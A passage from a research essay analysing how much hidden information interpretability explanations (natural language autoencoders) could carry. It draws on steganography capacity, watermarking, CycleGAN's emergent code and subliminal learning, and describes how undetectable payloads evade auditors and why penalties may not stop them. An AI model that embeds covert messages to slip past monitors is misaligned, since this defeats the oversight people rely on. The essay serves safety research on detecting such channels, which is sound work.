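| OPT-1.3b | 4.67 | 4.70 (101%) | 4.35 (96%) | 4.39 (95%) | 3.24 (70%) |
| Llama-2-7b | 3.52 | 3.57 (101%) | 3.38 (98%) | 3.33 (96%) | 2.48 (72%) |

The entropies shown are for the texts that range coding produced. The other methods' texts had slightly different entropies, and each method's share is calculated from the entropy of its own texts. The Discop result is for the better of its two versions; the other uses only about 40% of the entropy.

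Yan and Murawaki attribute the two shares above 100% to chance in a finite sample, so these shares don't contradict the theorem. Range coding used 99% to 102% of the entropy for messages from 32 to 8,192 bits long, so the result doesn't depend on a particular message length. Yan and Murawaki have no rigorous proof that their method reaches the limit, but it left very little capacity unused in their measurements.

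They also tested whether classifiers and people could tell the texts apart from ordinary output of the same models. Classifiers trained for the task were right 48% to 53% of the time, and three human judges 47% to 51%, where guessing would give 50%. This is what the theory predicts when the probabilities don't change.

Yan and colleagues object that such tests are unrealistic because they compare the text with a language model's ordinary output, whereas a censor reading someone's letters would compare it with human writing. This is a good objection when the text is a prisoner's letter, but a weak one when it is an AI-written explanation. Everyone knows that a model wrote the explanation, so the model's ordinary output is the right comparison.

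A more relevant weakness is that the text can end abruptly. Yan and colleagues note that in most experiments, generation stops as soon as the text contains the whole message. A method can then leave the probability of every token unchanged and still produce texts with unusual endings. An auditor could check for this quite easily in an NLA whose explanations usually finish their last paragraph.

### What is lost when the receiver sees only text

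These figures are based on tokens, but readers of an explanation normally see characters. The same characters can come from different tokens. In an example from Feng and colleagues, "mistrust" can be one token or "mis" followed by "trust". A receiver who splits the word differently from the sender will calculate different probabilities for everything after it and lose the rest of the message.

The limit for a receiver who sees only the text is therefore the entropy of the visible text. This can't be higher than the entropy of the tokens, since the tokens determine the text. To measure how much the ambiguity reduces capacity in practice, Feng and colleagues used Llama3-8b to continue 50 film reviews, with 100 hidden messages for each. They hid the messages with Discop and limited the model to its 128 most likely tokens at each step.

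With no protection against ambiguity, the texts held 2.82 bits per token, though a receiver might not have been able to read them. An earlier safeguard, SyncPool, reduced this to 0.95. Feng and colleagues' new method kept 2.66, 6% less than with no protection. In Chinese, with Qwen2.5-7b, the texts held 2.53 bits per token with no protection, 1.88 with SyncPool and 2.38 with the new method.

The loss is this small because the model usually continues in much the same way however the tokens divide a word. But the sender needs more computing time. For the English texts, the new method needed more than two runs of the model per token. SyncPool's losses grow with the number of candidate tokens, and according to Yan and colleagues, its capacity falls to zero when every token in the vocabulary is a candidate.

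A program that passes tokens directly from one model to another avoids the ambiguity. When an explanation is saved as ordinary text, the ambiguity reduces capacity, but only slightly with the newer method.

### From tokens to whole explanations

The most bits an explanation can hide is its length in tokens multiplied by the average entropy per token. The table applies this to the two length limits used for NLAs, 150 tokens in Bazzani and Mossing and 500 tokens in the original work. The first two entropies were measured on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7b, and the others are assumptions.

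| Average entropy per token | 150 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5.93 bits (GPT-2) | 890 bits | 2,965 bits |
| 3.52 bits (Llama-2-7b) | 528 bits | 1,760 bits |
| 1 bit | 150 bits | 500 bits |
| 0.24 bits | 36 bits | 120 bits |

In the last row, every token of the explanation is as predictable as the one with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Even the figure in the first row is far below the 2,580 bits that 150 tokens could carry if every string of tokens were equally likely.

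At eight bits per character, 528 bits holds 66 characters, 150 bits about 19, and 36 bits four. Compressing the message can fit in more. In *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report about three times the payload of earlier methods, but their method first compresses the message with a language model. It also changes the word probabilities somewhat, so the entropy limit doesn't apply to it, and they have not proved it secure.

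A real verbalizer's next word is probably easier to predict than the measured entropies in the table suggest. Those entropies come from base models, which have learned only to continue text. GPT-2 and Llama-2-7b were continuing web pages after ten words, when many continuations are plausible. A verbalizer has had further training, and it has an activation to describe and a fixed format to follow.

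Jiang and colleagues regard low entropy as a general limit on hiding messages in the output of modern language models, because these models concentrate their probability on a few tokens. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. With Discop, the distilled model's texts held 27% to 37% less hidden data than Qwen's, depending on the dataset, and Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to lower entropy. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in more than their training, both ran at temperature 0.7 (which lowers entropy), and the results are percentages of text length instead of bits per token. We can't infer from it the entropy of a model tuned to follow instructions, let alone that of a verbalizer.

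In NLA training, reinforcement tends to reduce the entropy, while the KL penalty discourages large changes. The entropy can't be close to zero, since two runs on the same activation usually give different explanations.

The entropy is probably concentrated in a few places. In the explanation of the Korean culture event, the words "American university" may have been almost certain while the name of the university was hard to predict. If the verbalizer was equally likely to name any of 32 universities, the choice could carry five bits, as much as about 20 predictable tokens. Invented details may therefore provide much of the capacity for an outside message, and a reader who has learned to ignore them would have no reason to look there.

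### What the receiver has to share with the sender

All the methods in the comparison require the receiver to repeat the sender's calculations. The receiver needs the same language model, prompt and secret key. The key generates a sequence of random-looking numbers that both sides use. For range coding, the two sides must also agree on the message's length beforehand.

The sender's and receiver's calculations must also match very closely. Yan and Murawaki warn that the same model can give slightly different probabilities on different hardware, and that even small shifts may make the receiver extract the wrong message. Yan and colleagues describe similar variation in models that run on a provider's servers, even when the prompt is identical. The capacities in the tables therefore assume a well-prepared receiver.

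For a verbalizer, the prompt includes the activation. A reader with the activation, the verbalizer's weights and the fixed text of its prompt can run the verbalizer over a finished explanation and recompute the probability of every word. The weights of the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B are public, and anyone who has the original passage can run Qwen on it to get the activation. A reader who also has the key could in principle receive a message whose length is close to the entropy limit.

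An auditor can make the same calculation without the key. Doing so would help expose a code that makes some words too common, but a message that leaves the word probabilities unchanged would look like ordinary random choices.

The sender in these experiments is the program that samples the words, while the language model only supplies the probabilities. In an NLA, the sender would likewise be whoever controls the sampling code.

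The reconstructor is in a much worse position than a reader who has the activation. It needs the activation to recompute the word probabilities, but has only the explanation to estimate it from. Even at an FVE of 0.75, that estimate would be a poor substitute, because these methods can fail over tiny numerical differences between machines.

The entropy limit therefore overstates how much of an outside message could reach the reconstructor. Because the message is independent of the activation,

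I(M; Z) ≤ I(M; Z | h) ≤ H(Z | h)

The first quantity is how much the text reveals about the message to a reader without the activation, and the second is how much it reveals to a reader with the activation. The inequality still holds if both readers also have a shared key. The first quantity need not be zero, since the receiver in the systems of Hopper and colleagues needs only the key and the history of the correspondence, not the probabilities of ordinary texts. Watermarking researchers have studied more closely how far the first quantity falls below the second.

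## What do watermarking results say when the reader does not know the word probabilities?

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a company puts into its model's text so that it can later recognise the text as its own. The pattern is an outside payload, usually a very small one. The company's detector has the text and a secret key, but usually not the prompt, so it can't recompute how probable each word was. A reconstructor is in much the same position, because it receives an explanation without the activation.

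### Favouring some words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, marked text by making some tokens more likely. Before each token, a program combines the secret key with the previous token and uses the result to sort the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then raises the probability of the green tokens. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Information Embedding*, write the rule as

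P(x) = Q(x) e^(δ g(x)) / Σ Q(y) e^(δ g(y))

Q(x) is the model's own probability for token x, g(x) is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and δ sets the strength of the mark. If the green tokens start with half the total probability, a δ of 2 raises their share to 88%.

The detector uses the key to recreate the lists, then counts green tokens. It doesn't need the model. If the lists are the same size, an unmarked text of 150 tokens will contain about 75 green ones, with a standard deviation of about six. A count of 110 would be more than five standard deviations above that, which would almost never happen by chance.

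This method changes the word probabilities. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%. About half the time the two words have the same colour and nothing changes. Otherwise, a δ of 2 raises the common word's probability to 98.5% if it is green and lowers it to 55% if it is red. Averaged over all keys, its probability falls from 90% to about 83%. Someone who compared enough marked text with the model's ordinary output would notice the difference.

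### Choosing the random numbers

A watermark can also leave the word probabilities unchanged and replace only the random numbers that select the words. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, start with a simple version that treats text as binary digits. With GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, each token takes about 17 digits. The key is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each digit. If the model gives the next digit a probability p of being 1, the program takes the next number on the list, u, and writes 1 if u is at most p and 0 otherwise. Since u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the digit is 1 with probability p, as it would be without the watermark.

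The detector gives each digit a score of ln(1/u) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. For text that has nothing to do with the key, the average score is 1. In marked text, a 1 tends to go with a small u and a 0 with a large u, which raises the average to

1 + ln 2 × H

where H is the entropy of the digit in bits. A digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an expected score of 1.69, one with a 90% chance of being 1 has 1.33, and a completely predictable digit has 1. The detector never uses p.

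The same formula gives a rough estimate of how well this would work on an explanation. An explanation of 150 tokens is about 2,550 digits long, and the total score for unmarked text of that length has a standard deviation of about 50. At one bit of entropy per token, the mark raises the expected total by about 104, or two standard deviations, which is weak evidence. At the 3.52 bits per token measured for Llama-2-7b, it raises the total by about 366, or seven standard deviations. So even the owner of the key might fail to find this mark in a short, predictable explanation.

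### Distortion-free and undetectable

The simple version is distortion-free, because it leaves the probability of every text unchanged when averaged over keys. But this only holds for one text. If the program reuses the same list of numbers, the new text will be correlated with the old one. This would be obvious with a verbalizer, because two runs on the same activation would produce the same explanation word for word.

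Christ and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, undetectability, which adapts the warden's game of Hopper and colleagues to language models. A tester with realistic computing time but no key can send the model any prompts, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if every such tester has only a negligible advantage in telling the marked model from the original.

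Their full scheme meets this standard by making the key numbers different for each text. The program samples the beginning of a text with genuine randomness and adds up −log₂ of the probability of each digit it writes. Once the total passes a threshold, the beginning is almost certainly unique. The program then feeds this beginning and the secret key into a pseudorandom function and uses the output to select the remaining digits. The output looks random to anyone without the key. The text doesn't mark where the beginning ends, so the detector tries every possible endpoint.

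The scheme assumes that one-way functions exist. Christ and colleagues prove that it almost never flags text written independently of the key, and that it almost always detects marked text with enough entropy, an amount that grows with the square root of the text's length. They also show that no undetectable scheme can mark very predictable texts, which appear so often that any change in their probability would be noticeable.

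### What the missing probabilities cost

The marks described so far only let a detector determine whether a text is marked. Researchers call them zero-bit marks because they contain no further message, although a mark's presence or absence could itself convey one bit. A multi-bit mark contains a message, such as a user's identity or the model version.

The steganographic methods that come close to the entropy limit require the receiver to know every word probability. In a longer version of their paper, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) call this requirement unrealistic for watermarks, because the probabilities depend on a prompt that the detector doesn't have. A multi-bit watermark must therefore use words that the writer can choose freely and the reader can interpret without knowing the alternatives.

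Guo, Kann and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking*, worked out how many bits per token are possible in one version of this problem. Their capacity is

max [ I(U; X) − I(U; S) ]

- S is the model's list of probabilities for the next token. The writer knows it and the reader doesn't.
- X is the token that appears in the text.
- U is a code symbol that the writer wants the reader to recover from X.

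I(U; X) is the information the token gives the reader about the symbol. I(U; S) is the part of the symbol that depends on the available words, which leaves less room for the message. The maximum is over every way of choosing symbols and tokens that preserves the original relationship between S and X, so the text keeps its usual statistics.

In their example, the model always chooses between two equally likely words, so each token has one bit of entropy. Any two words in the vocabulary are equally likely to form the pair. A reader who knew the pair could receive one bit per token, but this reader sees only the chosen word.

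The writer and reader can agree to split the vocabulary in half, with words in one half standing for 0 and words in the other for 1. U is the half that contains the chosen word. The word determines its half, so I(U; X) is one bit. In a large vocabulary, the two words on offer fall in different halves about half the time, and the writer can then choose either symbol. The rest of the time, both words are in the same half and the symbol is fixed. Knowing the pair therefore removes about half a bit of uncertainty about the symbol, which is I(U; S). The capacity is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits per token. For a vocabulary of V words, the exact figure is ⌊V²/4⌋ divided by the number of possible pairs, which is 0.505 for 100 words.

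The writer and reader also need a shared key, with half a bit of key per token in this example. The writer uses the key to scramble the message so that the text has ordinary statistics whatever the message is.

### Seeing ahead

The formula assumes that the writer knows the probabilities for a whole block of tokens before choosing any of them. Information theorists call this non-causal knowledge. It lets the writer see where the symbol is fixed and pick a code sequence that already has the right symbols in those places, so the reader doesn't need to know which places they were.

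Guo and colleagues considered diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text together. A verbalizer generates one token at a time, and its later probabilities depend on the tokens it has already chosen. A writer using the same two halves would therefore find out that a symbol is fixed only on reaching it. Half the symbols would then be random, so a quarter would be wrong, and the reader wouldn't know which. By standard coding theory, the capacity of such a channel is 0.19 bits per token.

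*ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) found the best possible code for this causal setting that leaves the word probabilities exactly unchanged. The capacity is the maximum of I(W; X), where W combines the message with the shared key and must be independent of the word probabilities. In the two-word example, the best code can rank the whole vocabulary. The writer picks the higher-ranked word of the pair to send a 1 and the lower-ranked word to send a 0. A word that outranks 90% of the vocabulary means a 1 with a probability of about 90%, while a word in the middle of the ranking gives the reader almost no information. On average, each token conveys about 0.28 bits.

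He and colleagues found a higher limit, the full entropy of the text. Gilani and colleagues point out that the decoder in that analysis effectively has access to the output distribution. He and colleagues also account for the bits needed to avoid false alarms. In a long text, the message bits plus log₂(1/α) can't exceed the total entropy, where α is the acceptable probability of finding a message in unmarked text. If α is one in a million, this leaves about 20 fewer bits for the message.

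The table compares the limits for the two-word example and applies them to an explanation of 150 tokens.

| What the two sides know | Bits per token | Bits in 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reader knows both words on offer | 1 | 150 |
| Reader sees only the chosen word, writer sees ahead | 0.5 | 75 |
| Reader sees only the chosen word, writer does not see ahead | 0.28 | 42 |

These limits apply to very long texts, so a real code would fit fewer bits into 150 tokens. The example is also artificial, since real word choices are neither evenly balanced nor random pairs from the dictionary.

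Guo and colleagues tested their approach on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, with blocks of eight tokens. They embedded 0.375 bits per token in text with an average entropy of 0.5, and fewer than 10% of the message bits were wrong. If the error rate were 10%, correcting the errors would use nearly half the capacity. The method also assumes that the reader has not only a key but also knows which token sequences are possible in each block and how probable each one is.

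### Marks in practice

Gilani and colleagues also built ArcMark, a watermark for ordinary language models. It arranges the vocabulary in a random order around a circle. The message and key determine a target point on the circle, and the program favours tokens near that point as far as it can without changing their overall probabilities. The random order and part of the target come from a hash of the key and the three preceding tokens, and the reader can recompute this hash. The reader tries every possible message and keeps the one whose targets best fit the text.

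The ArcMark experiments used messages of one to four bytes in texts of up to 300 tokens. Four bytes in 300 tokens is about 0.11 bits per token, far below what steganography achieves when both sides know the word probabilities. ArcMark recovered whole messages more often than the earlier distortion-free method used for comparison, especially when the messages were long.

The mark had little effect on the quality of the text. One measure is perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict a text more easily. For 300-token texts from Qwen3-8B, perplexity was 3.94 without a mark and between 3.82 and 3.89 with ArcMark, depending on the length of the message. The largest gap is about twice its statistical uncertainty. It may be due to chance, or to the program reusing the same key-derived numbers whenever three tokens recur. With two-byte messages, the models also did about as well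 as without a mark at answering questions, completing code and writing working programs.

According to the University of Chicago, Google watermarks the text of its Gemini model, and Gilani and colleagues mention that industry has adopted SynthID, a watermark for text, images and video. This adoption suggests that companies find the quality of watermarked output acceptable, though the benchmark results are more direct evidence. An auditor therefore can't rule out a hidden message just because an explanation reads well.

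### The price of surviving edits

A company wants its watermark to survive if someone changes a few words, so it has to repeat the mark within the text. Steganographic methods usually assume that the text arrives unchanged, which lets them use nearly all of its entropy.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that even the highest-capacity marks of this kind embed only about one bit per block of text with roughly 128 bits of entropy. A 150-token explanation has room for four such blocks, and so about four hidden bits, at Llama-2-7b's entropy, but only one block at one bit of entropy per token.

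The rate may be even lower than one bit per block. *Enhancing Watermarked Language Models to Identify Users* (2024) presents watermarks that can trace a text to a particular user, and gives each bit of the user's identifier its own block. The method may need a number of blocks proportional to L × λ to recover L bits reliably, where λ is roughly the length of the secret key.

But a mark can survive edits without needing that much entropy. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, replace the sampler's random numbers with the output of an error-correcting code that looks random to anyone without the key. The resulting text is a noisy copy of the code's output, and the decoder corrects both the noise and any edits. Their steganographic version tolerates a fixed fraction of substituted symbols, and the number of hidden bits still grows in proportion to the length of the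 text. *Enhancing Watermarked Language Models to Identify Users* puts the entropy this approach needs at the order of L + λ, a sum instead of a product. These results give only growth rates, so we can't tell from them how many bits would fit in 150 tokens.

Predictable text is harder to watermark in a way that survives edits. *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass) presents a scheme that tolerates random substitutions when only a fixed fraction of the tokens have one bit of entropy each. Earlier robust schemes generally needed more entropy per token or stronger assumptions about the text. The paper also shows that when every token has just one bit of entropy, no reliable watermark can survive an adversary who may change half the tokens.

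If an auditor reworded explanations before passing them on, a sender would have to hide less information in them so that the message could survive the rewording. The sender doesn't face this limit when the auditor passes explanations on unchanged.

### When the reader learns the code

In all these schemes, someone designs a code and gives the reader what it needs to decode it. The reconstructor in an NLA instead learns from examples, and it can pick up connections between wording and activation that nobody specified. In Bazzani and Mossing's training run, it learned from about a million explanations.

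A reader who knows the writer's habits can do much better than the two-word example suggests. The loss in that example comes from drawing word pairs at random from the whole vocabulary. In the four-word toy verbalizer, the writer always chooses either between "asks" and "inquires" or between "states" and "declares". If "asks" and "states" stand for 0 and the other two words for 1, the writer can always send either symbol. I(U; X) is then one bit and I(U; S) is zero, so the reader receives a full bit per word without seeing the activation. A reconstructor could learn such regularities from examples.

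The capacity formulas also assume that the message is independent of the word probabilities. This is true of an outside payload, but an activation payload is about the same activation that determines those probabilities. In Guo and colleagues' formula, I(U; S) reduces the capacity because it is information about the available words rather than the message. That information can help a reconstructor, since the available words are a clue to the activation. So 0.5 and 0.28 bits per token are not limits on an activation payload, even in the two-word example.

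## Can a hidden payload arise without anyone intending it?

An image translator developed a hidden code in 2017 although nobody had designed one. CycleGAN was then a new method for turning one type of picture into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps, without matched pairs to learn from. It trains two networks together. F turns a photograph x into a map, and G turns a map y into a photograph. Two more networks learn to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes F and G towards realistic output. Another part of the loss penalises errors in the round trip:

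‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Street maps don't show the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so many photographs fit the same map. The round trip can therefore succeed only if the generated map contains something that ordinary maps leave out. The hope was that G could recover the photograph from what the map visibly showed.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the method on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, and the round trip worked suspiciously well. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed only solid grey there, yet G restored the dots exactly when it turned the map back into a photograph. When the researchers amplified the local contrast of generated maps, areas that had looked plain showed a fine texture.

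They then added random noise to the maps. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, damaged the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Compressing the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the image did little harm, so most of the photographic detail must have been in faint, fine-grained variations.

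Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a photograph at two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map made G draw both trees, but adding one of the changes to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code had no simple dictionary matching changes to objects. They could also make G output almost any photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to almost any map. The pattern needed to do this became fainter as training went on, which they interpreted as a sign that G was learning to cooperate.

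Later researchers mostly treated the code as a defect. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) generates microscope images of cell nuclei, filters out the fine detail, and reports better results when other networks use the images. *StegoGAN* (2024) disrupts the hidden signal with noise and gives the unmatched information an explicit path inside the network. Chu and colleagues had suggested a similar fix, adding an image channel to hold whatever a map can't show.

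In the terms used for NLAs, the roof dots were an activation payload, since they described what G had to reconstruct. Like CycleGAN's objective, the NLA objective combines a reward for the round trip with a penalty for unusual output. But CycleGAN had far more room, because an image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 places for a faint variation, while a 150-token explanation has only 150. F also had better guidance, because gradients passed back through G and showed how to change each pixel. A verbalizer learns only from the scores of whole explanations, so it would probably have much more difficulty developing a code made of many tiny, coordinated changes.

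### Traits in unrelated data

A language model can also put information about itself into text without being rewarded for it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on those lists without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more often than it had before training.

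The lists contained no words about owls. A filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data for breaking the required format, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). Cloud and colleagues also had other language models search the data for the trait, but none found it, according to Hadley and Gultepe's *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). Computer code and written reasoning carried traits too.

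The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. When training changed only a very small add-on to the student's weights (a rank-1 LoRA adapter), the student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% when training could change all the weights.

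In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that skills can pass in the same way. They trained a teacher to count letters and collected its answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions, leaving out anything about counting or spelling. Training on these answers raised a student's letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%, so the gain came from something in the teacher's wording. The student's score rose to 59.8% when training changed only the attention layers in both teacher and student.

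The same team trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's numbers, a student replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and to none with men's names. The student could not learn a harder skill, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, from the teacher's sampled words. It needed training on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, and its predictions still explained only 38% of the variance, compared with 92% for the teacher's.

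In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that in 75% of their 900 tests, some other trait increased more in the student than the one the teacher had. For example, a teacher told to like emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how any of this is possible. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose that teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and that a small amount of training moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by η JᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and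 the teacher's own change is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is a squared length and can't be negative, so imitation never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If Δ came from a single small step that strengthened a trait, the student's step also strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged. A student that starts from other weights has a different J, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to Δ. The overlap is then no longer a square and can be negative. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this result for networks with separate outputs for the trait and for the imitation.

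The theorem covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the whole training process in a small image classifier. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits with ten of its outputs, while three spare outputs received no training. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise. It then correctly identified 55% of digits, compared with 10% by guessing.

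On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed slightly in a direction that improved digit recognition (average cosine 0.0075). When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, used a similar classifier to test how close the starting points must be. As they moved the teacher's initial weights away from the student's, the student's accuracy fell smoothly towards chance. Training the teacher in larger steps had the same effect. At one setting, the teacher was still 95% accurate and its spare outputs still contained about 1.8 bits of information about the digit, but the student could not learn to use that information and scored only 10.4%.

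### How strict the condition is

In the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), found that preferences can also pass between models that are not copies. They trained many small language models on number lists and counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

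| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 points |
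| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these shares are higher than chance would explain, so subliminal learning doesn't require a shared start, but the effect is usually far weaker without one. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled numbers, pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. The table's results, which come from sampled numbers, are more relevant to explanations because a reader sees only sampled words.

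A preference may pass between models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers when the models don't share the same starting model. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday instructions, and unrelated models trained on the answers can pick up its preference. Feng, Springer and colleagues report that people and AI judges can often identify the preference by reading the answers closely, which suggests that faint traces of meaning carry it.

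Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. In the experiments, students learned even random vectors with no meaning. But Dubiński and colleagues found that on the random-network task, the best single vector matched the student on familiar inputs and did much worse on unfamiliar ones, so a single vector does not explain everything.

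The link between trait and wording seems largely arbitrary. Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and student models, and the transfer of the preference became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. If meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives, had carried the preference, the noise should have weakened the transfer.

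Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on small adapters and disappears when all the weights are trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues attributed this result to using one learning rate for adapters of every size and too little data. Training all the weights on 500,000 lists transferred the preference strongly.

Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that the effect depends on context. One student named the wolf 98% of the time when tested with the system prompt it had trained with, and 13% of the time with an empty one. This dependence would do little to protect an NLA, because an NLA uses the same fixed prompts in training and afterwards.

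### From students to reconstructors

An NLA resembles both cases because its verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of one model and train on a round trip. Denamganaï studies the pair as an instance of emergent communication, in which networks develop their own signals because a shared reward depends on them. But the theorem about subliminal learning doesn't apply directly, because it concerns a student that learns to imitate its teacher's outputs, which a reconstructor doesn't do. The warm start also makes the two copies differ before their joint training begins.

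The warm start is closer to subliminal learning because it trains the verbalizer to imitate summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Any trait passed on this way could later appear in the verbalizer's explanations as an outside payload. The experiments across models suggest that this risk is small for a verbalizer built from Qwen and larger for one built from a close relative of Opus.

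The work on steering vectors offers a different parallel. Like a steered model, a verbalizer writes while an outside vector influences its computation, and its wording may reflect that vector in ways unrelated to meaning. A reconstructor built from the same model might be well placed to learn the connection. This is a conjecture, because Blank and colleagues did not study NLAs, and the verbalizer receives its vector at only one position in the prompt.

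The short length of explanations makes an unintended payload less likely. Blank and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 texts that all reflected one vector, while a reconstructor has to estimate a new activation from each 150-token explanation. A pattern that is detectable across 10,000 texts may be useless in one. However, the reconstructor can apply what it learned from all the earlier explanations to each new one. Subliminal learning experiments don't test how much a single text can convey to a model trained in this way.

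Human readers are a weaker safeguard than they may seem. In phantom transfer, an AI judge that had been told the preference removed every answer with even a subtle sign of it, yet the remaining answers still transferred it. In an NLA, people normally read the explanations after training, too late to affect which wording is rewarded.

Of the three differences, the penalty has been tested most directly, and the results are not reassuring. Kitkana and Arora added a KL penalty that held the student close to its original outputs early in training, and accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%. In one experiment with preference data, Feng, Springer and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty increased hidden transfer, although they had expected such constraints to suppress it. The increase occurred with every adapter size they tried and in students that trained all their weights.

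These experiments penalised the student, which receives the hidden information, whereas NLA training penalises the verbalizer, which sends it. But the teachers in subliminal learning did not need a new code, because their ordinary wording already reflected their instructions. A warm-started verbalizer's wording may also reflect the activation in ways that people can't see. If so, the penalty would help preserve those patterns for the reconstructor to learn.

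## Have trained explainers been found to use their slack?

Researchers have seen explainers write nonsense that a reconstructor could decode, and have found private codes in small synthetic experiments. Larger NLAs mostly show a less sinister problem, a lot of invented detail that hardly affects the score. Nobody appears to have reported an explanation with a hidden message unrelated to its activation.

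### Garbled and copied text

The most obvious case is the garbled text from some of the early runs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began without a warm start. As the FVE rose, the reconstructor got more and more information about the activation from strings that meant nothing to a person. That information was an activation payload, since the garbled text had no plain meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention these runs only briefly and give no scores for them.

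With the warm start and the KL penalty, the text stayed readable. The researchers think enough optimisation would probably still lead to steganography, but they have not observed it in the runs they report, although the quality of the writing fell steadily. Lek and colleagues measured a similar decline by having a judge model count defects such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and needless repetition. In their three reruns of the recipe, the average explanation gained between 0.7 and 1 defect over training. Clumsy prose is weak evidence of a code, because the reward doesn't depend on good writing and sentence fragments fit more content words into 150 tokens.

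An NLA can also score well by copying the source text. The reconstructor is built from the target's early layers, so if it receives the original words, it can repeat much of the target's computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the source, but that quotation doesn't dominate.

When Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer the activations from 12 consecutive positions instead of one, its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for their standard NLA. To test how well a reconstructor could do with copied text alone, they trained one on just the last 12 tokens of the source. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA.

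A quotation can give the reconstructor more information than it states. For example, Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA explanations often reveal an essay writer's native language better than Qwen3-8B can identify it from reading the essay. If a verbalizer only quoted the essay, the reconstructor could still recompute whatever the activation contains about the writer's language, but an auditor would see only text they already had. Bazzani and Mossing don't think this is a major problem yet, because the NLA that quoted more did about as well as the standard one on most of their tests of usefulness, and better on one.

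### Starting from false explanations

If the reward doesn't depend on truth, an NLA should be able to learn from false explanations. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment on initialisation that tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers used Anthropic's released training code, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, and changed only the warm-start summaries.

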